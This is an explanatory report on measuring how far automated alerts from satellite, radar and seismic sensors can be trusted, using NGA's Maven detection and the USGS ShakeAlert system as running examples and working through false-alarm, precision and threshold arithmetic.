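# How to measure whether AI intelligence alerts can be trusted in defence and emergencies

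## How sensor data becomes an alert

In this report, an intelligence alert is a message that software sends automatically when its analysis of sensor data indicates something of interest, such as a tank at the edge of a wood or the first tremor of an earthquake. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and emergency services rely on these alerts because satellites, radars and seismometers produce far more data than people can look through. The alerts are sometimes wrong, and the people who receive them often have little time to check before they fire a weapon or stop a train. Agencies therefore need to measure how far they can trust an alert, and understanding those measures requires knowing how the software produces one.

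This report uses two examples throughout. In one, an intelligence agency searches a satellite image for a military vehicle. In the other, a seismic network detects an earthquake and warns people before the shaking reaches them. Both follow roughly the same steps: collection, preprocessing, a model that scores candidates, a threshold, identification, sometimes human review, delivery, and action.

### NGA, Maven and ShakeAlert

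Geospatial intelligence is the use of imagery, maps and other data tied to a place to inform decisions in defence and disaster response. In the United States, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) leads this work. Whitworth (2025), then the agency's director, said in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* that its cloud storage exceeded 290 petabytes, and spoke of "millions of detects" a day. A detect is one object that software has picked out of the data. His successor, Bredenkamp (2026), predicts in *Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp* that the volume of incoming data will more than triple by fiscal year 2032.

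Two different systems are called Maven. NGA Maven is a computer-vision programme whose models find and label objects in imagery and video. The Maven Smart System is Palantir's software platform, which combines satellite imagery, drone video, intelligence reports and maps for commanders. Both grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to pick out objects in surveillance footage. NGA took over the geospatial part in January 2023. In March 2026 the Pentagon ordered oversight of the Smart System moved from NGA to its own AI office, which it renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November, as Newsroom America reported. How the move would affect NGA Maven was still unclear in April, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026).

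The Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, and a Pentagon official credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The user and strike figures do not measure how often detections were right. The "report card" that Whitworth offered for NGA's models measured only speed, with the delay in running them down 80% in a year.

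The seismic case is ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) runs for California, Oregon and Washington. According to the USGS, ShakeAlert detects an earthquake that has already started, rather than predicting one. It then estimates the earthquake's location, magnitude and shaking, and issues a message if the estimates pass certain thresholds. Licensed partners use the message to send warnings to phones or trigger automatic actions. The system works because data travel faster than seismic waves, and the weaker P-waves arrive before the waves that do most of the damage. ShakeAlert delivered more than 170 real alerts between 2019 and December 2025, according to a statement that KQED quoted.

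### Collection and preprocessing

The first difficulty in a satellite search is that the target fills so little of the image. In a 2025 interview with The Cipher Brief, Whitworth compared NGA's task with that of the camera at an airport passport gate. A traveller's face fills about 80% of that camera's field of view, while an object NGA needs to identify from space fills about 0.02%. The owner of a missile launcher, unlike the traveller, also generally doesn't want it to be seen. If cloud, a camouflage net or a shed roof hides the launcher completely, no later step can recover it from that image.

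A seismic network has gaps too, especially offshore. *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance*, a 2026 USGS paper, reports that the first estimate for the magnitude 7.0 earthquake off Cape Mendocino, California, came 15 seconds after the rupture began. That estimate gave a magnitude of only 5.6 and a location 10 km off. One station had triggered falsely, and by luck this error kept the estimated location fairly accurate, so an acceptable result can rest on bad data.

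Preprocessing puts raw data into a form a detector can use. For imagery, this usually means correcting distortions, tying each pixel to a position on the ground and cutting a large scene into tiles. A tile boundary may split a vehicle in two, and a position error will put a real tank in the wrong place. For seismic data, one standard method compares the average signal over a short window with the average over a long one. Steady traffic noise raises both averages, so their ratio stays near one, while a sudden jolt raises the short-window average first, so the ratio jumps. Douglas Given of the USGS described this method and filters that reject waves from distant earthquakes in an account of ShakeAlert.

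Faulty sensor data can still trigger an alert. On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert warned of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traced the alert to five seismometers. Three gave false readings because of malfunctioning communications, a fourth malfunctioned, and a fifth, in a town, was triggered by local noise. The software had safeguards against such signals, but they "proved insufficient".

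### Learned models and hand-written rules

NGA's computer vision uses machine learning. People label vehicles, aircraft and buildings in a large number of images, and engineers adjust a model until its output matches those labels. In a step called inference, the trained model processes a new image and outputs detections, each usually a box around part of the image with a category and a score between 0 and 1. The model contains no written definition of a tank, so if it labels a combine harvester as a tank with a score of 0.7, nobody can read the reason directly from the model. Such models tend to fail on scenes that differ from their training images, such as snow when most of the examples came from deserts.

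ShakeAlert's production detectors work largely by rules that seismologists wrote. The fastest, EPIC, declares an earthquake only when at least four stations have triggered and they make up at least 40% of the stations nearby, according to ShakeAlert's page about the algorithms. Another, FinDer, requires four neighbouring stations to exceed a ground acceleration of 2 cm/s². Anyone can inspect these rules and see that they guard against one or two bad instruments, but near Carson City five went wrong at once.

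Most sudden signals that reach an earthquake warning system are nuisance signals, and the system has only a few seconds of data from a few stations to tell them from an earthquake. *Reliable Real-time Seismic Signal/Noise Discrimination with Machine Learning* (Meier and colleagues, 2019) proposed machine-learning classifiers to reduce the false and missed alerts that result. Seismology is now adopting machine learning, starting in peripheral roles. *Implementation of a Machine Learning Classifier* (Lux, Henson and colleagues, 2024) reports that a test version of EPIC with a machine-learning classifier has run in real time since April 2023. The Southern California network already uses a deep-learning model routinely, but only to refine records of small earthquakes after automatic detection and before an analyst reviews them (*Improvements from incorporating machine learning algorithms into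 near real-time operational post-processing*, 2025).

A tester can count a detector's false alarms and misses without knowing whether it uses written rules or a trained model. The difference matters more when the detector needs fixing, because an engineer can rewrite a rule directly but has to retrain a model and then check what else has changed.

### Setting the threshold

Someone has to decide how high a score must be before the software sends an alert, and that choice trades false alarms against missed targets. Suppose a model finds four candidates in an image: a tank in the open with a score of 0.94, a tractor with 0.66, a tank under a net with 0.58 and a patch of shadow with 0.31. A threshold of 0.9 gives one correct alert and misses the second tank. Lowering it to 0.5 catches both tanks but also sends a false alert for the tractor. No threshold can separate the tanks from the tractor,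 because the model scored the tractor higher than the tank under the net. Only a better model or more data could separate them.

ShakeAlert's thresholds for estimated magnitude and expected shaking differ by alert channel. Shaking is given on the Modified Mercalli Intensity scale, which measures how strongly the ground shakes at a particular place. According to the State of California's *Earthquake Warning California*, the MyShake phone app sends alerts from magnitude 4.5 to places where weak shaking (intensity III) or stronger is expected, while the government's Wireless Emergency Alerts require at least magnitude 5.0 and light shaking (intensity IV).

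Both levels are deliberately set below dangerous shaking. USGS's *Phase 1 Technical Implementation Plan* for Alaska explains that an alert has to go out at a lower predicted level than the one people need warning of, to give them enough time before strong shaking. McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues (2025), in *ShakeAlert Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes*, found that warning times drop significantly between predicted intensities IV and V. But in their tests, the magnitude threshold could rise to about 5.5 without harming performance in large earthquakes, so some of today's alerts for small earthquakes are a policy choice.

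A low threshold makes unnecessary alerts more likely. On 24 June 2026, for example, a magnitude 5.6 earthquake near Willits, California, led to alerts for more than a million people, according to CBS News. *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans* (Palma, 2026) reports that one reached Reno, Nevada, more than 180 miles away, because the first estimate of the magnitude was too high. Christie Rowe, who directs the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, told Palma that she would rather receive an alert and feel nothing than miss one that mattered. That seems reasonable when a false alarm means spending a few seconds under a table. The same threshold policy would be hard to defend if the next step were an air strike, though it might suit a system that only suggests images for an analyst to open.

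### Identification

Identification means working out what a detected object is. For the satellite image, this means telling a tank from a tractor, then perhaps determining the type of tank, and finally establishing whose it is. A clear image of a truck may contain no evidence of who is driving it. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that targeting requires separating combatants from non-combatants, and that he wants several overlapping sources behind a positive identification.

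The equivalent for earthquakes is location and size. At Willits, the system correctly detected an earthquake but got its size wrong. A much more serious error occurred in the magnitude 7.1 Ridgecrest earthquake of July 2019, when ShakeAlert underestimated the magnitude. The software then gave most weight to EPIC, which uses only the first four or five seconds of P-wave data from each station, even after longer records had come in. McGuire and colleagues report that the estimate could not have reached 7.1 even if the data links had worked properly. The current version gives more weight to FinDer above magnitude 6.0 and adds satellite-positioning data for the largest events.

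The order of steps also varies. A vision model often produces a category and a score together, so it detects and identifies an object at the same time. ShakeAlert has to estimate an earthquake's magnitude before it can apply its threshold, so an error in that estimate can cause a false alarm or a miss.

### Review, delivery and action

At NGA, software first helps analysts choose which images to open, and the analysts then work out what the images mean, according to the agency's operations chief in MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*. Bredenkamp has said that humans stay in the loop "on decisions that matter the most", according to Breaking Defense's *AI blueprint coming soon to NGA to help operationalize GEOINT* (2026). That wording allows other decisions to be made without them, and the number of detections may be the reason. Spending ten seconds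 on each of a million detections would take one person almost 350 eight-hour shifts, and NGA has spoken of millions a day. Human review can also fail, because a tired analyst who has seen the software be right forty times in a row may approve the next detection without looking closely.

Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026) reported Palantir's position that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. But the gap between alert and action is shrinking. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, described going from identifying a target to a course of action to acting on it, "all from one system" (DefenseScoop, 2026). A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that using the platform for the targeting itself, instead of having people review its candidates, would be "a big deal".

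There is no time for a person to check a ShakeAlert warning before it goes out. Taking cover needs 5 to 15 seconds, according to the estimate McGuire and colleagues use, and delivery uses up part of the warning time. Delivery takes less than a second for many users over the internet and 2 to 5 seconds for MyShake. Wireless Emergency Alerts took from 4 seconds to tens of seconds when researchers last tested them, in 2019. A correct alert can therefore arrive too late to be useful. In the magnitude 7.1 Ridgecrest earthquake, only about 25–30% of the places with strong shaking could have had a usable warning, and none of the recorded sites with still stronger shaking could have had one, even with instant delivery.

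### Four outcomes and the problem of ground truth

Whatever the sensor, a decision to alert or stay silent has one of four outcomes.

| | Software sends an alert | Software stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Vehicle or earthquake is really there** | True alert | Miss |
| **Nothing of interest is there** | False alarm | Correct silence |

The Carson City message was a false alarm. The Willits alert was true if testers count by earthquake, since the ground did shake. If they count by place, the message to Reno looks more like a false alarm, because a correct magnitude estimate would not have extended the warning that far. Testers have to decide which to count by before any false-alarm formula means much.

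They also have to know which row of the table they are in. That requires ground truth, meaning a record of what was really there, established independently of the system under test. Earthquake warning has a good source for this. McGuire and colleagues describe how the USGS compares ShakeAlert's estimates with the national earthquake catalogue, which draws on longer records and slower analysis. The catalogue had no matching entry for the Carson City alert, and ShakeAlert's own summary of the event lists the true location, depth and time as "Not available".

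No such catalogue exists for vehicles in hostile territory. Inspectors cannot drive out to look, the other side hides its equipment and sets out decoys, and a vehicle may leave an hour after the satellite has passed. A strike can destroy the evidence of what it hit. An analyst's reading of the image often has to stand in for ground truth, although the analyst may be working from the same pixels as the model and make some of the same mistakes. Misses are the hardest errors to measure, because if software helps to decide which images people open, a vehicle it overlooked may be in an image that nobody opens, so nobody records the miss.

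A damage map is hard to check building by building in the first hours of a disaster, because roads are blocked, power and phone lines fail, and rescuers have more urgent work. The reports that do arrive tend to be from places that still have a connection, which may not be the worst hit. Even a false alarm with no damage to survey can take a while to understand. On the day of the Carson City alert, scientists were examining whether an algorithm error was to blame, as FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* reported. The USGS published its account of the five faulty stations 40 days later, and still called the analysis preliminary.

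## Measuring false alarms

Testers who have ground truth can count false alarms, but they still have to decide whether to divide the count by the number of harmless cases or by the number of alerts. If bombs are rare, 85% of the alerts from a cargo scanner may be false even though it wrongly flags only 5% of harmless parcels.

### The basic formulas

The scanner is an invented example from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that works for the Pentagon. In *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2015), 10,100 items pass through the scanner, and 100 of them contain explosives. It correctly alerts on 90 of those 100 and misses 10. It also raises false alarms on 500 of the 10,000 harmless items and correctly stays silent on the other 9,500.

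| Measure | Formula | Cargo scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of detection (recall) | true alerts ÷ (true alerts + misses) | 90 ÷ 100 = 0.90 |
| Probability of false alarm | false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct silences) | 500 ÷ 10,000 = 0.05 |
| Precision (positive predictive value) | true alerts ÷ (true alerts + false alarms) | 90 ÷ 590 = 0.15 |
| Negative predictive value | correct silences ÷ (correct silences + misses) | 9,500 ÷ 9,510 = 0.999 |
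| Prevalence | (true alerts + misses) ÷ all items | 100 ÷ 10,100 = 0.01 |
| False-alarm rate | false alarms ÷ time, area or distance | 50 per hour, if the test took ten hours |

The first two measures start from what was really in the parcel, which developers know when they run a test. An operator knows only whether the scanner has alerted, so precision and negative predictive value matter more to them. In this example, the scanner is very reliable when it does not alert, but more than five in six of its alerts are wrong.

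"False alarm rate" means different things in different fields. Weather forecasters usually measure the false-alarm *ratio*, the share of warnings that turn out wrong. It equals one minus precision, so the scanner's ratio is 0.85. Cazares notes that defence documents use "false alarm rate", "probability of false alarm" and "positive predictive value" interchangeably. A manufacturer could therefore quote a false-alarm rate of 5% and an operator one of 85% for the same test, and both would be correct.

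Infrared target detection has yet another definition. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (Bouwmans, Zakharova and colleagues, 2026) gives the field's usual "false alarm rate" as the area of all false detections divided by the number of pixels in the image. By that measure, one false patch of twenty pixels counts twice as much as ten one-pixel specks, although the specks would give an analyst ten times as many things to check. Some researchers instead count false alarms per video frame, which is closer to the analyst's workload.

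Accuracy, the share of all items judged correctly, is a poor guide when targets are rare. The cargo scanner judges 9,590 of 10,100 items correctly, or 95%. A scanner that never alerted would judge 99% correctly. The meaning of "accuracy" can also vary between papers. *CT-CFAR* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on radar, uses the word for the formula that the table gives for precision. A reader comparing two systems should look for the formula, or better still the four counts, before comparing percentages.

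### Why rare events make most alerts false

Precision depends on how common the target is as well as on the detector:

precision = (detection × prevalence) ÷ [detection × prevalence + false-alarm probability × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose an agency uses satellite images to check 10,000 sites for missile launchers, and 10 sites really have one. The software has a detection probability of 0.9 and a false-alarm probability of 0.01, one-fifth of the cargo scanner's. It finds 9 of the 10 launchers, but it also flags 1% of the other 9,990 sites, which is about 100 false alarms. Only 9 of about 109 alerts are right, a precision of about 8%.

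The next table keeps the software the same and changes only the number of real launchers.

| Sites with a launcher, out of 10,000 | True alerts | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 50 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 100 | 0.01 |

With 10 launchers, the software would need a false-alarm probability of about 0.0009 for half its alerts to be true. Raising the detection probability to 1.0 would hardly help, because it would add one true alert to a list of 109.

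The table also shows how an honest test can give misleading results. Developers often test on a set with about as many targets as harmless items, because real targets are expensive to collect. The cargo scanner would have a precision of 0.95 on such a set and 0.15 at the airport. Cazares considers a half-and-half test a sensible way to save money if testers use it only to measure detection and false-alarm probability. They can then put both numbers into the formula with a realistic estimate of prevalence.

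That estimate may come from past records or intelligence tips, and it will vary by place and season. A launcher detector will have higher precision over known missile bases than over empty desert. So a precision figure given without its prevalence is a poor guide to the detector's precision elsewhere.

### Adding a second stage

Cazares's remedy is to check the first scanner's alerts with a slower, more expensive scanner. The 9,510 items that caused no alert go onto the aircraft, and the other 590 go to the second scanner. It flags 88 of the 90 bombs that reach it and 25 of the 500 harmless items. Of the 113 final alerts, 88 are right, so precision rises from 0.15 to 0.78. Overall detection falls from 0.90 to 0.88, because the second scanner misses two bombs in addition to the ten that the first missed.

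The second scanner wrongly flags 5% of the harmless items it scans, the same share as the first. Most of the improvement comes from the higher proportion of bombs among the items it receives. Bombs made up 1% of the original cargo but make up 15% of the 590 suspicious items. In the published version of the article, *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (2017), Cazares gives the second scanner 20 false alarms instead of 25, which raises precision to 0.81.

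The second stage can't recover targets the first one misses, so the first threshold has to be low enough to let nearly every real target through. The stages also have to make different mistakes. If a second model examines the same satellite image and was trained on similar pictures, it may well mistake the same shed for a target. A radar image, or a picture taken from another angle, would be a stronger check. This is presumably part of why NGA's former director, Whitworth, wanted several overlapping sources behind a positive identification.

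### Searching open ground

Cargo arrives in separate pieces, so testers can count the harmless items that caused no alert. They can't make the same count for a detector that searches a road for buried bombs, because empty road isn't divided into separate items.

Testers could divide the road into sections, but the false-alarm probability would then depend on the length of the sections. Suppose a detector raises five false alarms along one kilometre of road with no bombs in it. With ten-metre sections, there are 100 harmless sections and the false-alarm probability is 5%. For the same detector and the same five alarms, the probability falls to 0.5% with one-metre sections and 0.005% with one-centimetre sections.

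Cazares therefore recommends a false-alarm rate for this kind of search. A rate of five false alarms per kilometre stays the same however the road is divided. For a satellite search, the natural unit is usually the square kilometre. Even a rate of 0.01 false alarms per square kilometre would give 100 false alarms in a scene of 10,000 square kilometres. The analysts checking these alerts may care more about false alarms per hour, which also depends on how many scenes arrive. An earthquake network needs a rate per year, since nobody can count the earthquakes that didn't happen. The false ShakeAlert message of December 2025 counts as one false alarm for that year.

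Precision and detection still work in open terrain, because neither formula uses correct silences.

### How radar sets its threshold

Radar engineers often choose an acceptable false-alarm probability first, then set the detection threshold to match. They call the resulting detector a constant-false-alarm-rate (CFAR) detector, although it holds constant the probability of a false alarm in each cell of the radar picture rather than a rate.

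Searching a large area requires a very low false-alarm probability for each pixel. In *An Efficient Method for Evaluating the Feasibility of Spaceborne SAR*, Kononov (2025) considers a satellite searching for ships in an area of 25 by 400 kilometres with synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which makes images by day or night and through cloud. If each pixel covers ten square metres, the area contains a billion pixels. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in the whole area to 1 in 100,000 requires a false-alarm probability of 10⁻¹⁴ for each pixel. Even a probability of one in a million per pixel would produce about a thousand false alarms.

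In Kononov's model, the threshold is the negative natural logarithm of the pixel's false-alarm probability, multiplied by the average noise power. For a probability of 10⁻¹⁴, the threshold is about 32 times the average noise power. The model assumes that the receiver's thermal noise is the only interference. But waves also reflect radar, and they are rougher in some places than in others, so using one threshold for the whole picture would cause many false alarms in rough water.

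Most CFAR detectors deal with this by setting a separate threshold for every cell. As Zhu and colleagues describe, the detector estimates the noise from surrounding cells, skipping the nearest ones in case the target spills into them, and multiplies the estimate by a factor to get the threshold. Suppose the factor is 10. In calm water with an average noise of 4 units, the threshold is 40, and the detector picks up a small boat returning 90 units. In rough water with an average of 12, the threshold rises to 120 and the detector misses the same boat. False alarms stay roughly steady as the noise rises, but the detector misses more real targets.

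A threshold based on the noise in a surrounding window can also fail to keep false alarms steady. A second ship inside the window raises the noise estimate and can hide the first. At the edge of a rough patch, the window may contain mostly calm water, which makes the threshold too low for the rough cells. Some versions use whichever half of the window is noisier, which reduces false alarms at such edges but hides more targets. Others use the quieter half, which hides fewer targets but allows more false alarms at the edges. Zhu and colleagues therefore distinguish the false-alarm probability that an engineer sets from the one that a tester measures afterwards, and only the measured one shows how the radar performed.

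### What repeated looks do

Each additional look increases both a detector's chance of finding a target and its chance of raising a false alarm. If software alerts when any one of *n* independent looks exceeds the threshold, its overall detection probability is 1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ, where *d* is the probability for a single look. In Kononov's example, ten looks with a detection probability of 0.369 each give an overall probability of 0.99. Over those ten looks, the false-alarm probability also rises, to about ten times its single-look value when that value is small.

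Requiring agreement between looks can work better. Suppose a satellite passes three times over the 10,000 sites in the earlier example, and each look has a detection probability of 0.6 and a false-alarm probability of 0.01.

| Rule | Detection | False-alarm probability | True alerts | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One look only | 0.60 | 0.01 | 6 | 100 |
| Alert if any of three looks is positive | 0.94 | 0.03 | 9.4 | 297 |
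| Alert if at least two of three are positive | 0.65 | 0.0003 | 6.5 | 3 |

The two-out-of-three rule performs better than a single look on both measures. Kononov applies similar reasoning to the pixels of one ship, choosing the smallest number of bright pixels that keeps the false-alarm probability for the ship below the probability for a single pixel.

This arithmetic holds only if the looks fail independently. Random noise in a receiver will probably differ on the next pass, but a shed shaped like a launcher will still be there. Three looks may all mistake it for a launcher, and their agreement would make the false alarm more convincing.

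### Measured rates for satellite fire detection

Satellite fire detection offers some of the best public evidence on false alarms, because researchers can check one satellite's detections against another's. The American GOES weather satellites stay above the same part of the Earth and can scan a region every 5 to 15 minutes, but their pixels are two kilometres wide. A sensor called VIIRS, on a satellite in a lower orbit, detects much smaller fires but passes overhead only a few times a day.

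In *Comparing a gradient boosting algorithm to the GOES FDC for wildfire detection*, Vanunu, Nadler and Karnieli (2026) compared the operational GOES fire product, which uses hand-written rules, with a machine-learning model they had trained on data from 2022 and 2023. They used VIIRS detections as ground truth. The test covered 1,273 GOES images from 2024 and about 77,000 VIIRS fire detections in five regions of North America, three of which were absent from the training data.

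The new model's precision was 0.87 in Texas, 0.88 in California and Oregon, and 0.81 in Arizona and Utah, so between 12% and 19% of its detections were false. Recall was much lower, at only 0.33 in Georgia, where many fires were small. In California and Oregon, the model detected 46% of the GOES pixels that contained at least one VIIRS detection, while the operational product detected 28%. For pixels with at least five VIIRS detections, the model detected 78% and the operational product 48%. The detection rate therefore depends heavily on how small a fire the testers include.

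Night made the largest difference. The operational product's recall rounded to zero in Georgia and Texas and was close to zero elsewhere. In 172 night images of Texas it made 13 detections, although more than 4,400 pixels contained fires. Its precision in Texas was still higher than the new model's, because it rarely raised an alert. A precision figure therefore needs a recall figure beside it. Many studies combine the two in an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. At night the new model's F1 ranged from 0.17 to 0.69 across the regions, so it was much better than the operational product but far from reliable in some regions.

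The amount of training data mainly affected false alarms. When Vanunu and colleagues trained on about 2,000 fire pixels instead of 66,000, precision in Arizona and Utah fell from 0.81 to 0.50, while recall in most regions changed by only a few percentage points. Training on 2,000 pixels from just April and May lowered precision further, to 0.42. A developer who reported only recall would have missed most of this decline in performance.

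The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the operational product because Vanunu and colleagues counted all its confidence categories when they measured precision, including ones that a cautious user might ignore. The US weather and ocean agency is also replacing the product with its Next Generation Fire System, which the study did not test and which NOAA (2026) expected to become fully operational later that year. The researchers chose images to match VIIRS detections, so fires were probably more common in the test than in everyday monitoring. If so, precision would be lower in everyday monitoring.

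GOES and VIIRS can place the same fire several kilometres apart, so a strict comparison with ground truth would count one real fire as both a false alarm and a miss. Vanunu and colleagues allowed a match within a block of three by three GOES pixels. This tolerance seems necessary, but it could also count some false detections near a fire as correct.

The German company OroraTech runs its fire detector on board satellites and aims to send an alert within ten minutes of a pass. *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (Rötzer, Pörtge and colleagues, 2026) tested the company's models on 124 hand-labelled scenes, in which fire covered about one in 9,000 usable pixels. The best model reached an F1 of 0.744 when scored on whole fires rather than pixels, with a fire counted as found if the model marked any part of it. Reflected sunlight was a persistent source of confusion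 because it can look like a weak fire in the single infrared band the model used.

Rötzer and colleagues also compared the OroraTech model's detections in one scene with those from VIIRS. Both found 103 clusters of fire, VIIRS alone found 33, and the model alone found 3. If VIIRS were perfect, the model's precision would be 97% and its recall 76%. But the three extra detections coincided with clear hot spots and may have been fires too small for VIIRS to detect. Every scene in the dataset contained at least one confirmed fire, so the results don't measure how often the model would raise an alarm over land where nothing was burning.

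### Measuring ship detection

Testers can check some satellite detections of ships against the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which many ships use to broadcast their identity and position. But the ships of most interest to a coastguard or navy may have switched AIS off. A tester who relies on AIS alone will record a correct detection of one of these "dark" vessels as a false alarm, and if the software misses one, the error may go unrecorded.

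*In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain* (2026) reports results for software that matches ships between two satellite images of the same waters. Its first test used seven image pairs containing 999 vessel data points. The paper's "valid" precision and recall exceeded 0.80 in all but one pair. The "real" figures were lower, especially in crowded anchorages where similar ships lay close together. Off Dakar, the software recovered 8 of 10 matches that AIS had confirmed, and also matched a dark vessel across both images.

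These figures measure whether the software can recognise a ship again, not how often it mistakes a wave for a ship. Kononov's very low false-alarm probabilities for radar come from a model and simulated trials. They can help an engineer choose a satellite design, but they can't replace a count of false alarms over real, rough water by someone who knows which ships were there.

### Do people stop responding?

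False alarms take time to check, and they may also change how people treat the next alert, which is known as the "cry wolf" effect. *Human probability matching behavior in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reports a laboratory experiment in which about nine in ten participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. If half the alarms were true, they responded to about half. Most of the others responded to nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

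Matching, which means responding to alarms only as often as they are true, works badly when people can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, someone who responds to every alarm makes the right choice 75% of the time. Someone who responds to a random 75% of alarms is right only 62.5% of the time and ignores a quarter of the real emergencies.

False alarms also slow people's responses. *System operator response to warnings of danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) found that people took longer to respond when a smaller share of warnings was true. In an emergency, the delay may make a response useless.

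Cazares's 2017 article describes two cases outside the laboratory in which people silenced alarms. In 1987 an Iraqi jet attacked a US warship near Bahrain and killed 37 sailors. Someone had turned off the ship's audible radar alarm because its frequent beeps bothered him, and the operator was looking away when the visual warning appeared. At Los Angeles airport in 2006, controllers silenced a radar system's alarm after a false alert, and two days later two aircraft nearly collided. These cases show that people disable alarms, but not how often false alarms are the cause. On the warship the complaint was about the frequent beeping, which can annoy people even when the alerts are correct.

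A study of working air traffic controllers found no simple cry-wolf effect. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar records from five US control centres, where nearly half of the warnings about possible mid-air collisions were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that they ignored true alerts or responded more slowly. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. The likely explanation is that they could see the aircraft on their own screens and judge each alert for themselves, which laboratory participants often can't do.

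Evidence on public warnings points the other way. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter found that US tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false-alarm ratio. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. The study was observational, so other differences between the areas could explain part of the result. Still, a family at home has much less information to check a warning against than a controller at a radar screen, which could help explain why the findings differ.

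How many false alarms a recipient will tolerate therefore depends partly on whether they can check the alerts. An analyst who can open the original image in a few seconds may tolerate many. A commander who receives only a symbol on a map is more like the laboratory participant, and will probably need higher precision before the alerts are useful.

### Choosing a threshold by its costs

Engineers plot the trade-off between misses and false alarms as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, with the probability of detection on one axis and the probability of false alarm on the other. The curve shows the possible combinations, but someone still has to choose one.

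Accepting more false alarms can help a system detect fires earlier, as the GOES fire product shows. Vanunu and colleagues looked at 51 known fires and first counted only detections in the product's two most reliable confidence categories. On that setting, the product detected six fires before both VIIRS and the new model. Adding a category with more false alarms raised that to nine and revealed two fires that the stricter setting had missed. The product's first detection of one fire, Blue Stem, came 170 minutes earlier. The study did not count how many extra false alarms a fire service would have had to check, so its results alone are not enough for a service to choose between the two settings.

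A full comparison of two thresholds weighs extra misses against extra false alarms. In the launcher search, a detection probability of 0.9 and a false-alarm probability of 0.01 gave 1 miss and about 100 false alarms. A stricter threshold might give probabilities of 0.7 and 0.001, resulting in 3 misses and about 10 false alarms. It avoids 90 false alarms but adds 2 misses, so it is the better choice unless a miss does at least 45 times as much harm as a false alarm.

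The same reasoning works for a single alert. If the probability that it is true is *p*, acting makes sense when:

*p* > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If missing a fire is 50 times as bad as sending a crew for nothing, the crew should go whenever the probability of a fire exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. This policy would still be right even though nearly all the crew's trips could be false alarms. If striking the wrong vehicle is nine times as bad as letting the right one go, a strike requires a probability above 90% that the vehicle is the right one. Both thresholds assume that events given a certain probability happen about that often, which may not be true of a model's raw scores.

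Different users of one system can need different thresholds. NASA (2026) advises some users of its satellite fire data to accept fewer detections to avoid false alarms, and others to accept more false alarms because missing any fire would be worse. An agency can support both groups by sending the confidence value with each alert instead of discarding every alert below one fixed threshold.

Developers often choose a threshold without mentioning how much harm each type of error does. Rötzer and colleagues used the threshold that gave the highest F1 on a separate set of images. This method is common and convenient, but F1 gives false alarms and misses the same weight, and a fire service would rarely agree that they are equally harmful.

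False alarms also do more harm when there are too many alerts to check. Suppose one analyst can examine 40 alerts a day. The looser launcher threshold produces 109 alerts, 9 of them true. If the analyst takes them in random order, the first 40 will contain only about 3 real launchers. The stricter threshold produces 17 alerts, 7 of them true, and the analyst can check them all, so it finds more launchers in practice despite being less sensitive. Sorting the looser threshold's alerts by score removes this advantage, because the analyst checks the 17 strongest first and still has time for 23 weaker ones.

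## Measuring identification separately from detection

A detector can correctly find an object but misidentify it. If a model finds a lorry and labels it a missile launcher, the detection is correct, but a commander who trusts the label may destroy the lorry. Agencies therefore need a second score, identification accuracy, the share of correctly detected objects that the software labels with the right type or identity.

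Multiplying the two scores gives the end-to-end rate. Suppose a search area contains 100 launchers, and the software has a detection probability of 0.9 and an identification accuracy of 0.8. It finds 90 launchers and labels 72 of them correctly, so its end-to-end rate is 0.72. Of the other 28, it missed 10 and mislabelled 18.

A second system with a detection probability of 0.8 and an identification accuracy of 0.9 also has an end-to-end rate of 0.72, but it misses 20 launchers and mislabels 8. An analyst who opens every detection would do better with the first system, because they can correct a wrong label but won't see a launcher the system missed. If nobody checks the labels, labelling a launcher as a lorry has the same effect as missing it, so the two systems perform equally.

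The multiplication is valid only if testers measure identification on the objects that the detector found. Developers often test an identification model on neatly cropped pictures, each with one vehicle in the centre. In service, the detector may cut off half the vehicle or include part of the one beside it, so an accuracy of 0.8 measured on the neat pictures could be too optimistic.

### From detection to identification

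The idea of separate levels comes largely from John Johnson, a US Army scientist who studied night-vision equipment in the 1950s. He measured the detail observers needed for each task as the number of pairs of black and white lines the equipment could resolve across the target's narrowest dimension. His results, published in 1958, became known as the Johnson criteria. Later users added a level called classification between detection and recognition.

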